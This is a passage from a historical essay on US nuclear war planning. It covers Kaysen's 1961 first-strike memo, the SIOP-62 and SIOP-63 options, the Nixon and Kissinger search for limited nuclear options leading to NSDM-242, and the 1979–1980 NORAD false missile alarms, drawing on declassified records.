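Kaysen proposed a first strike on the Soviet forces that could reach the United States. He counted 88 aiming points: 46 home bases for bombers, 26 staging bases from which bombers could fly on to America, and 16 points at missile sites. He ruled out American missiles because they were too unreliable and would be hard to land at the same time, so he based his calculation on bombers.

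1. The staging bases could wait for about an hour, which left 62 points for the first wave. Censors removed this assumption from the memorandum, but Burr found it in a less heavily censored summary.
2. About a third of the 62 points, or 21, were close enough to another point for one bomber to attack both. That reduced the number of bombers needed over their targets from 62 to 41.
3. If a quarter of the aircraft failed on the way, 41 ÷ 0.75, or about 55, would have to enter Soviet airspace.

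The bombers would fly in low at many different places and drop all the first-wave bombs within 15 minutes. Kaysen estimated that this wave might kill fewer than a million people, and probably not many more than 500,000. The United States would keep most of its forces in reserve and tell Khrushchev that it would spare Soviet cities as long as he spared American ones.

Kaysen acknowledged that much of this was guesswork. The Soviets might have more missile sites than he had counted. Some bombers might be at other bases or already in the air with bombs on board, and missile submarines might be at sea. He called the 25 percent loss rate "quite arbitrary". It made no allowance for Soviet air defenses, which American intelligence believed lost most of their effectiveness below about 1,000 feet. The first wave would also leave the medium-range missiles aimed at Western Europe untouched. He suggested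 striking them immediately afterward or deterring their use by threatening Soviet cities.

Small failures could have been catastrophic. Kaysen calculated that even a few megatons on American cities could kill 5 to 13 million people, mainly because so many lived in New York and Chicago. He admitted that whether Khrushchev would hold back his remaining weapons was "a matter of speculation".

His strongest argument was that the choice might be between "go" and SIOP-62, rather than between "go" and "no-go". That was fair if the ground war had already failed and the president had decided to use nuclear weapons. But almost any attack looks moderate beside SIOP-62, and a president whose ground war had failed could also have accepted defeat or negotiated. In the actual crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev corresponded privately, and Khrushchev dropped his deadline on 17 October.

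Kaysen's plan also needed surprise, so it would have added an option for starting a nuclear war but would not have helped a president who had just learned of incoming missiles.

### The September briefing and the questions for General Power

On 13 September, the Joint Chiefs of Staff briefed Kennedy on SIOP-62 and argued against having many options. Eight days earlier, Kaysen, a member of Kennedy's staff, had finished his memorandum arguing for one more option. The evidence for the briefing is its prepared script, which became widely available when Sagan (1987) published it in *SIOP-62*. The script shows what the briefer intended to say but not how Kennedy responded. The released text gives no death figures, though the censored charts may have included them.

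On 19 September Taylor, in *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to Gen. Lemnitzer, September 19*, sent eight questions for General Power, the head of the planning staff, to answer at a meeting with Kennedy the next day. They are in the first person, as if Kennedy had written them. In fact Taylor had sent him the list and suggested forwarding it, and Kennedy agreed. Several questions follow Kaysen's memorandum closely. One even uses Kaysen's figure of 16 options, although the briefer had given 14. Whoever drafted the list, it shows what Kennedy's advisers thought he still needed to know after a formal briefing:

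- Could he exclude particular targets or whole areas from the attack, and if not, how soon could planners prepare a version that allowed it? According to Burr, the exclusions in question were cities, government centers, China and the Eastern European satellites.
- Could he stop the attack if the enemy surrendered?
- If the first weapon destroyed a target, could he prevent the others from hitting it?
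- What would happen if the alert force took off on a false alarm, and how vulnerable would the country then be?
- Would the follow-on forces go to fixed targets, or could commanders redirect them once they knew what the first wave had destroyed?

Burr reports that the list also included a question about whether a limited first strike was feasible. The other questions dealt with Soviet missiles facing Europe and with fighter-bombers that a ground war might need. Taylor also advised Kennedy to separate existing controls from planned ones when judging the answers, a distinction he said the briefing "last Thursday" had left unclear. (The 13th was a Wednesday, so Taylor may have misremembered the day.) If Power said that flexibility would reduce military effectiveness, Taylor advised Kennedy to find out whether the loss was serious enough to rule the option out in practice.

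The record of the 20 September meeting, which General Clifton, a military aide, wrote partly from Taylor's notes, contains no answers. It is short, so Power may have given answers that were left out. It mostly covers intelligence. Power said that the United States had usable photographs of only 10 percent of the Soviet Union and that there might be many more missile sites than the 20 launch pads already found. Lemnitzer and Taylor disputed this. Power believed that the danger of a Soviet surprise attack was greatest then and during the coming year. He said that the United States should strike first if general nuclear war was inevitable.

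Kennedy asked how quickly the Soviets could launch their missiles. A week later Lemnitzer reported that fueled missiles with crews on alert would take 5 to 10 minutes to launch, while unfueled missiles on routine standby would take up to three hours. This mattered for Kaysen's proposal because a raid lasting 15 minutes could catch a force on routine standby but might be too slow against one on alert.

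Lemnitzer answered the criticisms of SIOP-62 on 11 October. He called the plan "far better than anything previously in existence" and accepted the need for more flexibility, but said this was not yet practical because too few American weapons could survive an attack. He expected the next plan to be more flexible. Burr reads the reply as tacitly rejecting Kaysen's proposal, leaving Kennedy without an alternative to SIOP-62's massive attack. It is unclear whether Taylor passed the reply on to Kennedy.

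### What McNamara asked for and what the Chiefs resisted

Separately, McNamara had already asked the Chiefs on 5 May 1961 how they could give the president more choices in a general war. According to the Strategic Air Command history of SIOP-63, he was particularly interested in keeping some forces in reserve and in being able to spare cities, government centers or whole countries.

In the Chiefs' reply of 15 June, Lemnitzer agreed that greater control was desirable but objected to much of the policy behind the request. The Chiefs opposed "controlled response", which meant fighting a nuclear war in limited stages, with pauses for negotiation. They thought it would weaken deterrence and raise the risk of defeat. They also opposed any procedure that relied on guesses about the enemy's intentions, and any controls that required lengthy consultations between governments. They offered a "limited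 number of carefully planned new options", but not before SIOP-63.

Their best objection was that restraint would work only if the Soviets could also limit their attacks, and control their forces well enough to stop during a pause. Kaysen saw the same problem and wrote that Soviet strike plans might be as automatic as American ones. This was a good reason not to count on a limited war staying limited, but a weaker reason to deny a president the means of trying to limit one. If the attempt failed, the president could still order full retaliation, provided that enough weapons survived.

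Some of the resistance was about attitude. In August 1961 an advisory council to the Chiefs complained in a paper that a civilian draft of national security policy overemphasized control and avoiding casualties, and warned that such caution could destroy the "all-important will to win".

The Chiefs disagreed about the guidance for SIOP-63 and sent McNamara their differing views on 18 August. Censors have removed the main point of disagreement. All the Chiefs accepted that a president might need to spare China, the satellites or government centers. McNamara then gave them a new draft, written mainly by Alain Enthoven, a civilian official in his department, and the Chiefs issued the final guidance on 27 October.

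### What SIOP-63 added

The five options in SIOP-63 differed in what they attacked, whereas the numbered options in SIOP-62 had reflected only how much time the forces had been given to prepare. The guidance divided the targets into three groups: nuclear forces, other military targets outside the main urban areas, and military, industrial and government targets in cities.

| Option | Circumstances | Targets attacked | Targets held back |
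|---|---|---|---|
| I | United States preempts | Nuclear forces | Other military targets; targets in cities |
| II | United States preempts | Nuclear forces and other military targets | Targets in cities |
| III | Warning of a Soviet attack | Nuclear forces | Other military targets; targets in cities |
| IV | Warning of a Soviet attack | Nuclear forces and other military targets | Targets in cities |
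| V | Warning of a Soviet attack | All three groups | None |

A president could spare China or any Soviet satellite state under every option. The attack on nuclear forces left out the Soviet Union's national military command, perhaps so that someone could still end the war. Strategic Air Command historians counted as many as 4,000 courses of action in the plan.

The president had less freedom than that number suggests. Most of the courses must have been combinations of the same few choices, and Burr concludes that every attack option would still have meant using nuclear weapons on a massive scale. The forces committed to the plan in August 1962 had 3,419 weapons, slightly more than the 3,267 in Kennedy's SIOP-62 briefing. Planners wanted a 90 percent chance of severe damage to bomber bases, known missile sites and similar targets.

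The planners also gave the options unequal attention. Where assignments conflicted, their guidance was to favor Option V, the full attack. They gave the lowest priority and the least effort to Option III, which they thought very unlikely to be used. Lemnitzer reportedly doubted that anyone would ever execute it. Yet Option III was the most restrained reply available to a president who learned that Soviet missiles were on their way.

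McNamara heard a briefing on the finished plan at Offutt on 20 June 1962. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on SIOP-63 reports that he asked General Power for tables showing the weapons used, the expected damage, the surviving Soviet forces and the casualties under each option. He wanted the estimates, which would require war games, by 1 October. The plan took effect on 1 August, so for at least part of its first two months a president could choose among the five options without the comparison of consequences McNamara had requested.

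### The briefing of September 1962 and the president's book

A team from the Joint Staff briefed Kennedy on SIOP-63 on 14 September 1962. Contemporary documents show little about the briefing beyond its date. Lemnitzer sent Kennedy the briefing materials on 22 September, but the State Department's historians could not find them. A proposed outline survives in the Joint Chiefs' files.

In his covering memorandum, Lemnitzer suggested keeping the briefing book in the Joint War Room at the Pentagon whenever Kennedy was not using it. He explained that the plan changed often, that its contents were extremely sensitive, and that "only a few minutes are required to deliver it to the White House". This arrangement seems to have been normal for such material. Two days earlier, Lemnitzer had told Bundy that a courier would be on call to return some other nuclear briefing scripts to Joint Staff custody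 (Lemnitzer, 1962, *Joint Chiefs of Staff Briefing NATO Nuclear Capabilities and Problem Areas*).

In a surprise attack with 15 minutes' warning, a few minutes was a large part of the time available, and Kennedy might not have been at the White House. The arrangement would have been adequate for studying the plan outside a crisis. The Office of the Historian records no reply from Kennedy.

Kennedy may also have heard about the plan that spring. His naval aide, Captain Tazewell Shepard, wrote on 1 August 1962 that Lemnitzer had told the president at a SIOP briefing "last spring" that he could not carry out the plan without consulting the Defense Department. Shepard added that the president's emergency satchel therefore did not contain certain information, but censors have deleted the words that identify it. The historians found no other trace of this briefing, and Shepard's account of it relies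 on a recollection several months old.

In November 1962 the Chiefs sent McNamara the guidance for SIOP-64. They described its changes as "minor in nature" and said that a significant departure from SIOP-63 was neither necessary nor desirable.

### How long the alternatives took

Kaysen had a rough alternative on paper within seven weeks of his call with Rowen. He said only detailed studies and exercises could show whether it would work, and the Chiefs took another five weeks to reply. McNamara's reform took almost fifteen months, from his request in May 1961 until SIOP-63 came into effect. The planners needed about eight months of that to turn the guidance into a finished plan. Much of the rest was spent arguing over what a president should be able to choose. A president with 15 minutes' warning could not have done any of this work, and in September 1961 the only finished plan was SIOP-62.

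## The Nixon briefings and the long search for smaller options

On 27 January 1969, a week after taking office, Richard Nixon heard a briefing on SIOP-4, the current version of the war plan. *The Nixon Administration, the SIOP, and the Search for Limited Nuclear Options* (Burr, 2005) includes the briefer's text and other records from Nixon's presidency. SIOP-4 descended from SIOP-63, the plan that came out of McNamara's reforms, and had much the same basic options. Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, thought these options were too destructive to be believable threats and wanted smaller ones. Nixon did not sign an order for them until January 1974, and the resulting plan, SIOP-5, took effect in 1976, after he had left office.

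### What Nixon heard

Colonel Don LaMoine of the Joint Staff prepared the briefing. Air Force censors removed much of its discussion of the options, but the released parts show how the briefer presented the president's choice. Hoffman, in *Four Minutes to Armageddon*, describes Nixon with the decision handbook open in front of him while the briefer explained three groups of targets and dozens of further decisions. The briefer told Nixon that the plan was flexible and that carrying out an order was straightforward, but that the difficulty lay in "the evaluation and selection of the many attack responses available". In a slow crisis, a president could settle some questions early, such as whether to attack particular countries. In a sudden emergency, officers would have to discuss all of them with the president, "perhaps in no more than a very few minutes".

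The briefer warned Nixon that he might have too many choices for the time available, but Nixon later complained of having too few. Both could be true, because most of the choices were variations on a few very large attacks.

The evidence for Nixon's reaction that day is secondhand. According to Burr's *The Limits of Limited Nuclear War*, a National Security Council staff member said Nixon was "appalled". Kissinger told colleagues four years later that the briefing "didn't fill [Nixon] with enthusiasm".

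The diary of Nixon's chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, gives better evidence of how Nixon felt about the plan that spring. On 11 May 1969, Nixon flew back from Florida on the National Emergency Airborne Command Post, a Boeing 707 equipped for commanding forces in a crisis. On board he took part in a test exercise, which Burr thinks probably involved practicing the SIOP options. Haldeman wrote in his entry for that day that "it was pretty scary" and that Nixon asked many questions, especially about "kill results". Haldeman added, "Obviously worries about the lightly tossed about millions of deaths."

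Officials could not have given Nixon firm answers because estimates of deaths were uncertain. A staff study from about the beginning of February estimated that American forces could kill 90 million people, or 40 percent of the Soviet population, even after a Soviet first strike. But in the White House's *Verification Panel Meeting* (1969), a record of a discussion that October, David Packard, the deputy secretary of defense, said the fatality calculation before the panel was not consistent with the SIOP. Someone else said many people thought the computer underestimated deaths.

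Smaller nuclear options could reduce the killing if war came, but Nixon and Kissinger also wanted them to make nuclear threats more convincing in peacetime. The New York Times' *Nixon Was Torn by Prospect of Nuclear War, Papers Show* reports that American officials worried adversaries would not believe a threat so terrible. At the Pentagon lunch on 27 January, someone, probably Nixon or Kissinger, had asked about military actions that might "jar" North Vietnam into concessions, according to the National Security Archive (2023).

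### Five options and a narrow range

The targeting policy behind SIOP-4 divided the targets into three groups:

- **Alpha:** Soviet and Chinese strategic nuclear forces outside cities, together with the main military and political control centers.
- **Bravo:** other military targets outside cities, such as barracks and airfields.
- **Charlie:** nuclear forces inside cities, and 70 percent of urban industry.

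The president could choose among five combinations of these. The table gives approximate figures for 1971, which Burr took from a report by a committee that Kissinger chaired. Each bomb or missile warhead counts as one weapon.

| Type of attack | Target groups | Weapons | Installations attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemptive | Alpha | 3,200 | 1,700 |
| Preemptive | Alpha and Bravo | 3,500 | 2,200 |
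| Preemptive | Alpha, Bravo and Charlie | 4,200 | 6,500 |
| Retaliatory | Alpha and Bravo | 3,200 | 2,100 |
| Retaliatory | Alpha, Bravo and Charlie | 4,000 | 6,400 |

The smallest options used about three-quarters as many weapons as the largest. A president who had just learned of incoming missiles would have had only the two retaliatory options, with 3,200 or 4,000 weapons.

The number of installations varied much more. Adding Charlie to a preemptive attack on Alpha and Bravo took only 700 more weapons but covered another 4,300 installations, or about six for each weapon, because many stood close together. A president who left out Charlie would have removed two-thirds of the installations from the largest attack but only a sixth of the weapons.

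A president could reduce the totals somewhat by using withholds, which spared whole countries or left the command centers in Moscow and Beijing intact so that there would be someone to negotiate with. The largest possible attack on China would have used about 600 weapons, so leaving China out of the smallest option would still have meant using at least about 2,600. By 1973 the smallest option had shrunk to 2,500 warheads, according to the State Department's *Summary Report of the Inter-Agency Working Group on NSSM 169*.

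The 1971 list also lacked SIOP-63's option of answering a Soviet attack by striking only nuclear forces. Burr says the basic options had stayed the same, so the difference may be in how officials described them. Such a reply had an obvious weakness by then, since many Soviet missiles would already have left their silos. Kissinger complained in 1973 that parts of the plan would send American warheads into "empty holes".

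In his first annual foreign policy report, in February 1970, Nixon asked whether a president under attack should have only "the single option of ordering the mass destruction of enemy civilians". Taken literally, this misdescribed the plan, which had two retaliatory options. One left out the city targets, and even the full attack used most of its weapons against military forces. The 1973 working group noticed the same confusion in public debate, where people generally assumed that the United States would aim at population and industry.

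But the complaint was fair about the scale of the killing. An attack with 3,200 nuclear weapons would have caused mass civilian deaths even if planners had aimed none of them at cities. Nixon's two retaliatory options differed in their targets, but neither could have served as a limited response to a limited attack.

Regional commanders also had contingency plans, outside the SIOP, for using a few nuclear weapons. In August 1973 General Jasper Welch, a Pentagon planner, thought it "a shame" that the president had not heard of them. A September 1969 report on possible attacks against North Vietnam included two nuclear options, according to the National Security Archive. One would have used low-yield weapons to block three passes into Laos. American officials could evidently plan a small nuclear strike on a country with no nuclear weapons, but it was much harder to design one against the Soviet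 Union, which could strike back.

### The Joint Chiefs' defense of the SIOP

Soon after the January briefing, Kissinger asked the Pentagon to study options smaller than an all-out strike. At a National Security Council meeting in February, he suggested that the superpowers might use "smaller packages" of weapons in a war instead of their full arsenals. The Joint Chiefs replied in a report that the SIOP was fine and that changing it would weaken it. Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird forwarded the report with a memo, and Kissinger wrote "What does this mean?" at the top of it.

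The Chiefs still held that the plan's strikes would work properly only if carried out together. In their example, which Burr recounts, an attack on a few Soviet missile bases might lead Soviet commanders to launch their other vulnerable weapons before a second American strike could destroy them. Those weapons could destroy American forces that the full SIOP needed. Even if the Soviets did not retaliate at once, they would put their forces on higher alert, which would make any later American strike less effective. The Chiefs also thought that talk of small strikes would make the threat of a large one less frightening.

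Lemnitzer had made a similar argument in 1961, when the Soviet Union had only a few intercontinental missiles. By 1969 it had many more, so a failed attempt at restraint could do the United States more harm. But the Chiefs' argument assumed that the full SIOP would accomplish something worth protecting, and their own later analysis cast doubt on that. Laird ordered a detailed study of the plan in August 1970, and the Chiefs completed it the following April. Kissinger's committee drew on the study when it concluded that American forces "cannot destroy a significant part of the Soviet nuclear delivery capability". The full attack could still devastate Soviet industry, but it could do little to protect Americans. A small strike that disrupted the full attack would therefore have sacrificed less than the Chiefs implied.

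Kissinger, the president's main adviser on nuclear policy, also had trouble finding out what was in the plan he was trying to change, because the officers who wrote it decided how much of it he could see. In March 1970 he flew to Strategic Air Command headquarters to learn more. General Bruce Holloway, who led both the command and the joint planning staff, reported by cable that the briefings "were well received" and that his officers had "deliberately" avoided "certain aspects of the SIOP". In a phone call that day, Kissinger seemed skeptical about "limited options" that involved an "enormous number of missiles", though Burr cautions that parts of the conversation are unclear.

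Communications were a harder obstacle to overcome. In July 1969 Kissinger requested a study of how well American forces could respond to a less than all-out attack. A later official history summarized its "gloomy" findings. The United States had a "good capability" to carry out a preplanned attack, but its command centers were not suited to limited nuclear war. Neither the Pentagon center nor its backup at Fort Ritchie, Maryland, could be expected to survive. The airborne command post, on which Nixon had practiced in May, had only "limited capability".

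A single planned attack requires only one order to go out before the command centers are destroyed. In a limited war, leaders would need to find out what the first strike had done, communicate with the enemy and send further orders, perhaps for days. Better planning could not have made this possible without new equipment.

### How the request became an order

Nixon did not press the matter very hard. At a meeting in California in July 1970, Kissinger raised the need to reform what he called the "horror strategy", but Nixon showed little enthusiasm for ordering a study. Kissinger later admitted that the war in Vietnam also took up much of their attention.

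The work gained momentum in early 1972, when Laird asked John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, to lead a review of targeting. One reason was pressure from the White House. The other was that planners would have to find new targets for thousands of warheads. The United States was fitting its missiles with several warheads that could each hit a separate target, partly to overwhelm Soviet missile defenses, and a treaty was about to restrict those defenses.

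Foster's panel proposed keeping the existing SIOP attacks and adding smaller ones. Kissinger then asked for a review by several agencies in a document called National Security Study Memorandum 169 (NSSM 169). The resulting State Department report of June 1973 described four types of option:

- **Major attack options:** massive attacks on the Soviet Union or China, planned so that a president could attack either country without the other.
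- **Selected attack options:** moderate attacks on one region or type of target, each forming part of a major option.
- **Limited nuclear options:** generally smaller strikes for circumstances that planners had not foreseen. Planners could prepare them in advance or during a crisis.
- **Regional nuclear options:** strikes by forces already in an area to stop an invasion there. Commanders might be able to work out the details only shortly before launch.

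Planners were thus least likely to finish the smaller options before a crisis. The working group hoped that preparing the larger attacks would speed up the rest, since planners could reuse some pairings of weapons and targets. It estimated that turning the new policy into operational plans would take 24 months after the president approved it.

Kissinger wanted Nixon to know the options thoroughly before a crisis. In a 1972 conversation recorded in a memo that the National Security Archive obtained, he said Nixon should spend about two days after his second inauguration studying the options and their consequences, so that he would understand them "in his bones". This does not seem to have happened. Seven months after the inauguration, Kissinger told officials that Nixon had heard only a SIOP briefing, three or four years earlier.

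Two meetings on 9 August 1973 show why progress was so slow. The White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1973) describes a breakfast at the Pentagon where Admiral Thomas Moorer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, warned against any change that would "degrade the present SIOP". Kissinger asked, "Isn't that Catch 22?" William Clements, the deputy secretary of defense, called the draft presidential order "deceptive" because the forces were not flexible enough to do what it asked. James Schlesinger, by then the secretary of defense, thought they would be in time. But he told Kissinger, "You tell us what message you want to convey," and said nobody could make the forces more flexible until leaders explained what they wanted.

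Kissinger wanted to see concrete options for specific places before advising Nixon, while the planners wanted to know the political purpose before they drew up the options. Kissinger called this a problem of "the chicken and the egg".

Later that day Kissinger took up the subject with a larger group. The State Department's *Minutes of Verification Panel Meeting* record his complaint that four years of discussion had produced no conclusions, "probably by JCS design". Vice Admiral John Weinel of the Joint Staff replied that planners could not change the SIOP until the president approved the new policy. Once he did, Weinel said, the work would be 5 percent complete after 50 days and 98 percent after 720. Kissinger told the Chiefs to begin planning as though Nixon had already signed.

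Kissinger also predicted that Nixon would refuse to order the SIOP in a crisis: "if that's all there is, he won't do it." He feared that a president with only enormous options would do nothing and the Soviets would take advantage. General Butler, who later commanded the strategic forces, had the opposite concern, that the launch procedure biased presidents toward firing. Kissinger's prediction was one adviser's guess about one president, and the two men may have had different crises in mind. Butler was concerned with missiles already on their way, while Kissinger was mostly thinking of a Soviet attack on an ally or another country. Having few options could plausibly make a president more likely to order a massive strike in the first case and to do nothing in the second.

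A war in the Middle East and the Watergate scandal delayed the order until the new year. In a memo to Nixon titled *Nuclear Policy*, Kissinger wrote that no president had yet given guidance on how to plan for a nuclear conflict. This was an exaggeration, since Eisenhower had approved the target mix for SIOP-62. Kissinger asked permission to sign the order himself. Nixon circled the words "me to sign" and wrote, "RN will sign."

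Nixon signed National Security Decision Memorandum 242 (NSDM-242) on 17 January 1974. It called for a "wide range of limited nuclear employment options" that would show an enemy that the situation was serious and that the United States wanted to exercise restraint. The major attacks remained available in case the war could not be kept small. Kissinger wrote in his memo that the first limited options would reach the president within three months.

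### The case against limited options

Officials in several agencies doubted that a limited nuclear war would stay limited. In January 1972, Kissinger's committee found no "reliable evidence" that the Soviet Union had plans to answer a limited attack with limited strikes. It also saw no sound way to predict whether Soviet leaders would negotiate or launch a large attack. William Colby of the CIA told the August 1973 meeting that the Soviets intended to strike first, and heavily, as soon as they saw signs that the United States was about to use nuclear weapons. Kissinger answered that they would "be looking for excuses not to escalate", but the State Department minutes don't record him giving any evidence for this.

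General Richard Yudkin, who worked on Air Force studies of small nuclear strikes, had offered a more careful defense in 1969. He accepted that using a few weapons would increase the pressure for an all-out attack, but he believed each side would have even stronger reasons to avoid launching one, because doing so would lead to its own destruction. The NSSM 169 group agreed that nobody could guarantee control over escalation. It argued that the new policy would let a president try, without requiring it or giving up the ability to launch a major attack.

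An August 1974 CIA study gave some support to each side of the debate. It judged that the Soviets would probably develop the means for some limited nuclear operations, for instance in Europe or against China, but were less likely to apply the idea to intercontinental attacks. On that evidence, a limited war was most plausible if both superpowers kept their strikes away from American and Soviet territory.

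Soviet leaders might also not recognize a limited attack as limited. In April 1973 General John Meyer, who then led the Strategic Air Command, doubted that they would see "as limited" any attack "exceeding a few missiles", particularly in a crisis. An attack could also send the wrong signal. Schlesinger said at the August breakfast that destroying Soviet forces near the Chinese border could suggest an alliance between Washington and Beijing that might not exist. Colby wanted to tell the Soviets about the idea of limited strikes beforehand, so that they would not react automatically. Kissinger saw a conflict, because he wanted them to fear that a war might get out of hand and also to help prevent that.

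Winston Lord, the State Department's head of policy planning, raised a different objection in December 1973. He sent Kissinger a staff paper warning that so many plans for limited use could lead to "overconfidence in the applicability of nuclear escalation". The paper said that the NSSM 169 report came close to treating the use of nuclear weapons as routine, and that the Soviets might be better at exchanging limited strikes. Kissinger wrote that it was a "good paper though I disagree with much of it".

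Lord's objection about overconfidence was the hardest to answer. Doubts about the Soviet response applied even more strongly to an attack with 3,200 weapons, but adding small options created the risk of overconfidence. A president who would never have ordered the SIOP might order a strike with ten weapons, and then be unable to stop the escalation. Kissinger's committee had also warned in 1972 that limited strikes could be "more tempting" in a crisis. Researchers have since tested in experiments whether smaller options have this effect.

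In March 1974, Schlesinger publicly defended the policy, saying the trouble was "not having sufficient options between massive response and doing nothing", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Schlesinger’s Limited Nuclear Options*. That description left out conventional forces. The NSSM 169 group had warned that allies might do less to improve their conventional forces if they thought American strategy was relying more on nuclear weapons.

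### The limited option for Iran

One story suggests that military planners had a very different idea of "limited" from Kissinger's. It comes from Fred Kaplan's book *The Bomb*, and The Christian Science Monitor's *‘The Bomb’ offers a chilling reminder of the dangerous futility* retells it. In 1974 the Joint Chiefs showed Kissinger a limited option for responding to a Soviet invasion of Iran, then an American ally. It called for firing 200 nuclear weapons at military targets in the southern Soviet Union. Kissinger reportedly screamed, "Are you out of your minds? This is a limited option?"

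Records from the time support the story's background. At the August 1973 breakfast, Kissinger said the United States "wouldn't have an idea what to do" if someone attacked Iran. Schlesinger suggested flying some F-111 bombers there as a message, then perhaps privately mentioning the Soviet oil fields on the Caspian Sea. The National Security Archive's *1974 U.S. War Game Launched 54 Nuclear Weapons in Iran* (2015) describes a Pentagon war game, SCYLLA III-73, that also involved Soviet forces crossing into Iran.

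These records do not confirm the figure of 200 weapons or Kissinger's outburst. A 1974 Pentagon memo, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Too Mild a Nuclear Option*, even reports the opposite complaint, that many of the limited options seemed "too timid" to him. He thought a mild attack might encourage an enemy to continue fighting or to reply in kind. The Federation presents this as an early doubt that Kissinger soon overcame. But he had been asking for limited options since 1969, and the official collection places the memo after Nixon's order.

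Both complaints could be genuine. Kissinger wanted an attack small enough for the Soviets to see as restrained, yet damaging enough to make them stop. There may have been no attack that met both conditions in response to an invasion by a large army.

In the war game, the team playing the Soviet Union became more determined to achieve its original aims after the American side used nuclear weapons in Iran, according to the game memo published by the National Security Archive. The Soviet team then used nuclear weapons against five American aircraft carrier groups, bases on Guam and Iranian troops. It regarded these strikes as "large but non-strategic" and meant to leave the next major escalation to the United States. The Soviet players did observe a limit, but it allowed far more destruction than a limited American strike was supposed to provoke. The memo still gave an optimistic assessment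 of limited strikes as signals. The game is weak evidence about real Soviet behavior, since the players were presumably Americans.

### What the order produced

On 3 April 1974 Schlesinger signed the detailed guidance that planners needed to carry out Nixon's order. It set requirements for the major and selected attacks, including a 90 percent or higher expectation of damage in some cases, but discussed limited options only in general terms. The Strategic Air Command history of the planning staff shows that the staff was still revising SIOP-4 then.

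Progress was slow even at the top of the Pentagon. The Defense Department's *Limited Nuclear Option (LNO) Discussion* (1974) contains notes of a 2 December meeting at which Schlesinger and the service chiefs heard about a possible strike on Soviet oil supplies. Schlesinger asked how much "SIOP worship" there was and whether it was holding up the work. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs said the war in Southeast Asia had broken that habit, because bombers and carriers had left their SIOP duties to fight there. But he worried that crews would become less ready if they came to feel their main mission mattered less.

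Almost eleven months after Nixon's order, the group was still discussing who should write the political guidance for limited options. Schlesinger saw no need to rush and thought the United States would need such options by about 1979. Some of the delay therefore came from Schlesinger, a civilian who had publicly argued for the policy, as well as from the planners who disliked it.

By mid-1975 Kissinger had lost patience. He told a group of arms control experts that he had spent years asking for a war plan and "they can't do it". He said the SIOP was "still the same" and the planners in Omaha had gained only "some theoretical planning capability". SIOP-5 took effect early the next year, seven years after Nixon's first briefing. Burr writes that it still consisted mainly of large attacks, which were useless for the signaling Kissinger and Schlesinger had wanted.

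The Carnegie Endowment (2020), drawing on Kaplan's book, describes a later attempt at reform, which it dates to the Reagan administration. Franklin Miller and Gil Klinger, civilian officials in the Defense Department, went through the plan in detail. Klinger drew a circle with a fifty-mile radius around Moscow and counted the weapons aimed at targets inside it. This account is secondhand and concerns the concentration of weapons on one city, so it is not good evidence about the size of the limited options at that time.

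The plans eventually included small attacks. Burr does not say exactly when, but he reports that by the George W. Bush administration the limited options ranged from 2 to 120 weapons. The largest of these would have used less than 4 percent as many weapons as the smallest option Nixon had in 1971.

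## What false alarms and exercises show about deciding in minutes

No president has had to choose a nuclear strike with missiles on the way. The nearest evidence comes from false alarms, in which officers had minutes to judge whether an attack was real, and from exercises in which presidents practiced the decision. During the American alarms of 1979 and 1980, officers found the error before anyone brought President Carter into the emergency conference. Carter took part in a 1977 exercise, but his choice is not public. The records therefore cover the officers and procedures around a president much better than the decision itself.

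### The alarm of 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack appeared on the live warning displays at NORAD. The main account of the event is a report to Carter by Harold Brown, the secretary of defense. Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, forwarded the report in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979).

According to Brown, NORAD's staff could not tell at first that the attack was false. But within 60 seconds, officers at the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed that the display showed more than 200 submarine missiles on their way, while the radars that should have detected them were working normally and had found none. The warning satellites had not registered any launches either. The duty officer at the Pentagon called a "Threat Assessment Conference", one level below the conference that includes the president. Its members judged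 the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm, so nobody convened the higher one.

By then, ten fighters had taken off, as had the president's airborne command post, without the president, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) adds that bombers and missiles went on "full alert", but Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had gone to a higher state of alert. Brown had an interest in reassuring the president, but he was writing within two weeks of the event and had access to the military's records.

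Accounts also disagree about NORAD's assessment. A National Security Archive headline says NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an "Attack Was Underway". The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says that after eight minutes NORAD was confident that *no* attack was under way. The second version fits Brown's report, so the headline is probably missing the word "no".

The officers took only six or eight minutes to check the alarm, but a real attack might have arrived sooner. A Pentagon official had told Carter in 1977 that a submarine missile would give a little over five minutes' warning. The officers established the truth only because they were willing to spend most or all of that time checking.

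NORAD was testing software that simulated an attack, and the test data somehow crossed into the live system. The press mistakenly reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. After four months of investigation, NORAD's commander wrote in a letter, published by the National Security Archive, that his staff could not reproduce the failure. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing but did not get one because of a "lack of funds".

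### Three alarms in ten days

Brown explained three more alarms to Carter the following year in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). On 28 May, false counts of 2,020 and 9,000 missiles appeared at two command centers for about six seconds, too briefly for anyone to act. The alarm on 3 June lasted more than half an hour.

| Minutes after the first false display | Event on 3 June 1980 |
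|---|---|
| 0 | The Strategic Air Command's display shows 2 submarine missiles, then 200 |
| Under 2 | The command sends bomber crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 6 | Its display shows 2,020 missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 missiles, and the duty officer opens a conference |
| Shortly afterward | The Pentagon's display shows 220 land-based missiles that have supposedly already landed; officers upgrade the conference, and NORAD reports that there is no attack |
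| 32 | The threat conference ends |
| 33 | The Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

A small NORAD computer that prepared warning data for other command centers was putting random 2s in place of zeros. NORAD's own screens received the data by another route and never showed the false missiles. Radars and satellites also detected no missiles. Brown wrote that duty officers had therefore known from the beginning that the alarm was probably false.

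The forces still took precautions automatically. The Strategic Air Command started its bombers' engines even on doubtful data because aircraft on the ground were easy targets. The Pacific Command launched its airborne command post because officers had convened a threat conference. According to the National Security Archive, officers found the warning false before the command post took off, yet it stayed in the air for several hours. None of these steps could fire a weapon, but Soviet officers might have seen them as preparations for an attack. When reporters asked about a possible "chain reaction", an American defense official would not rule it out.

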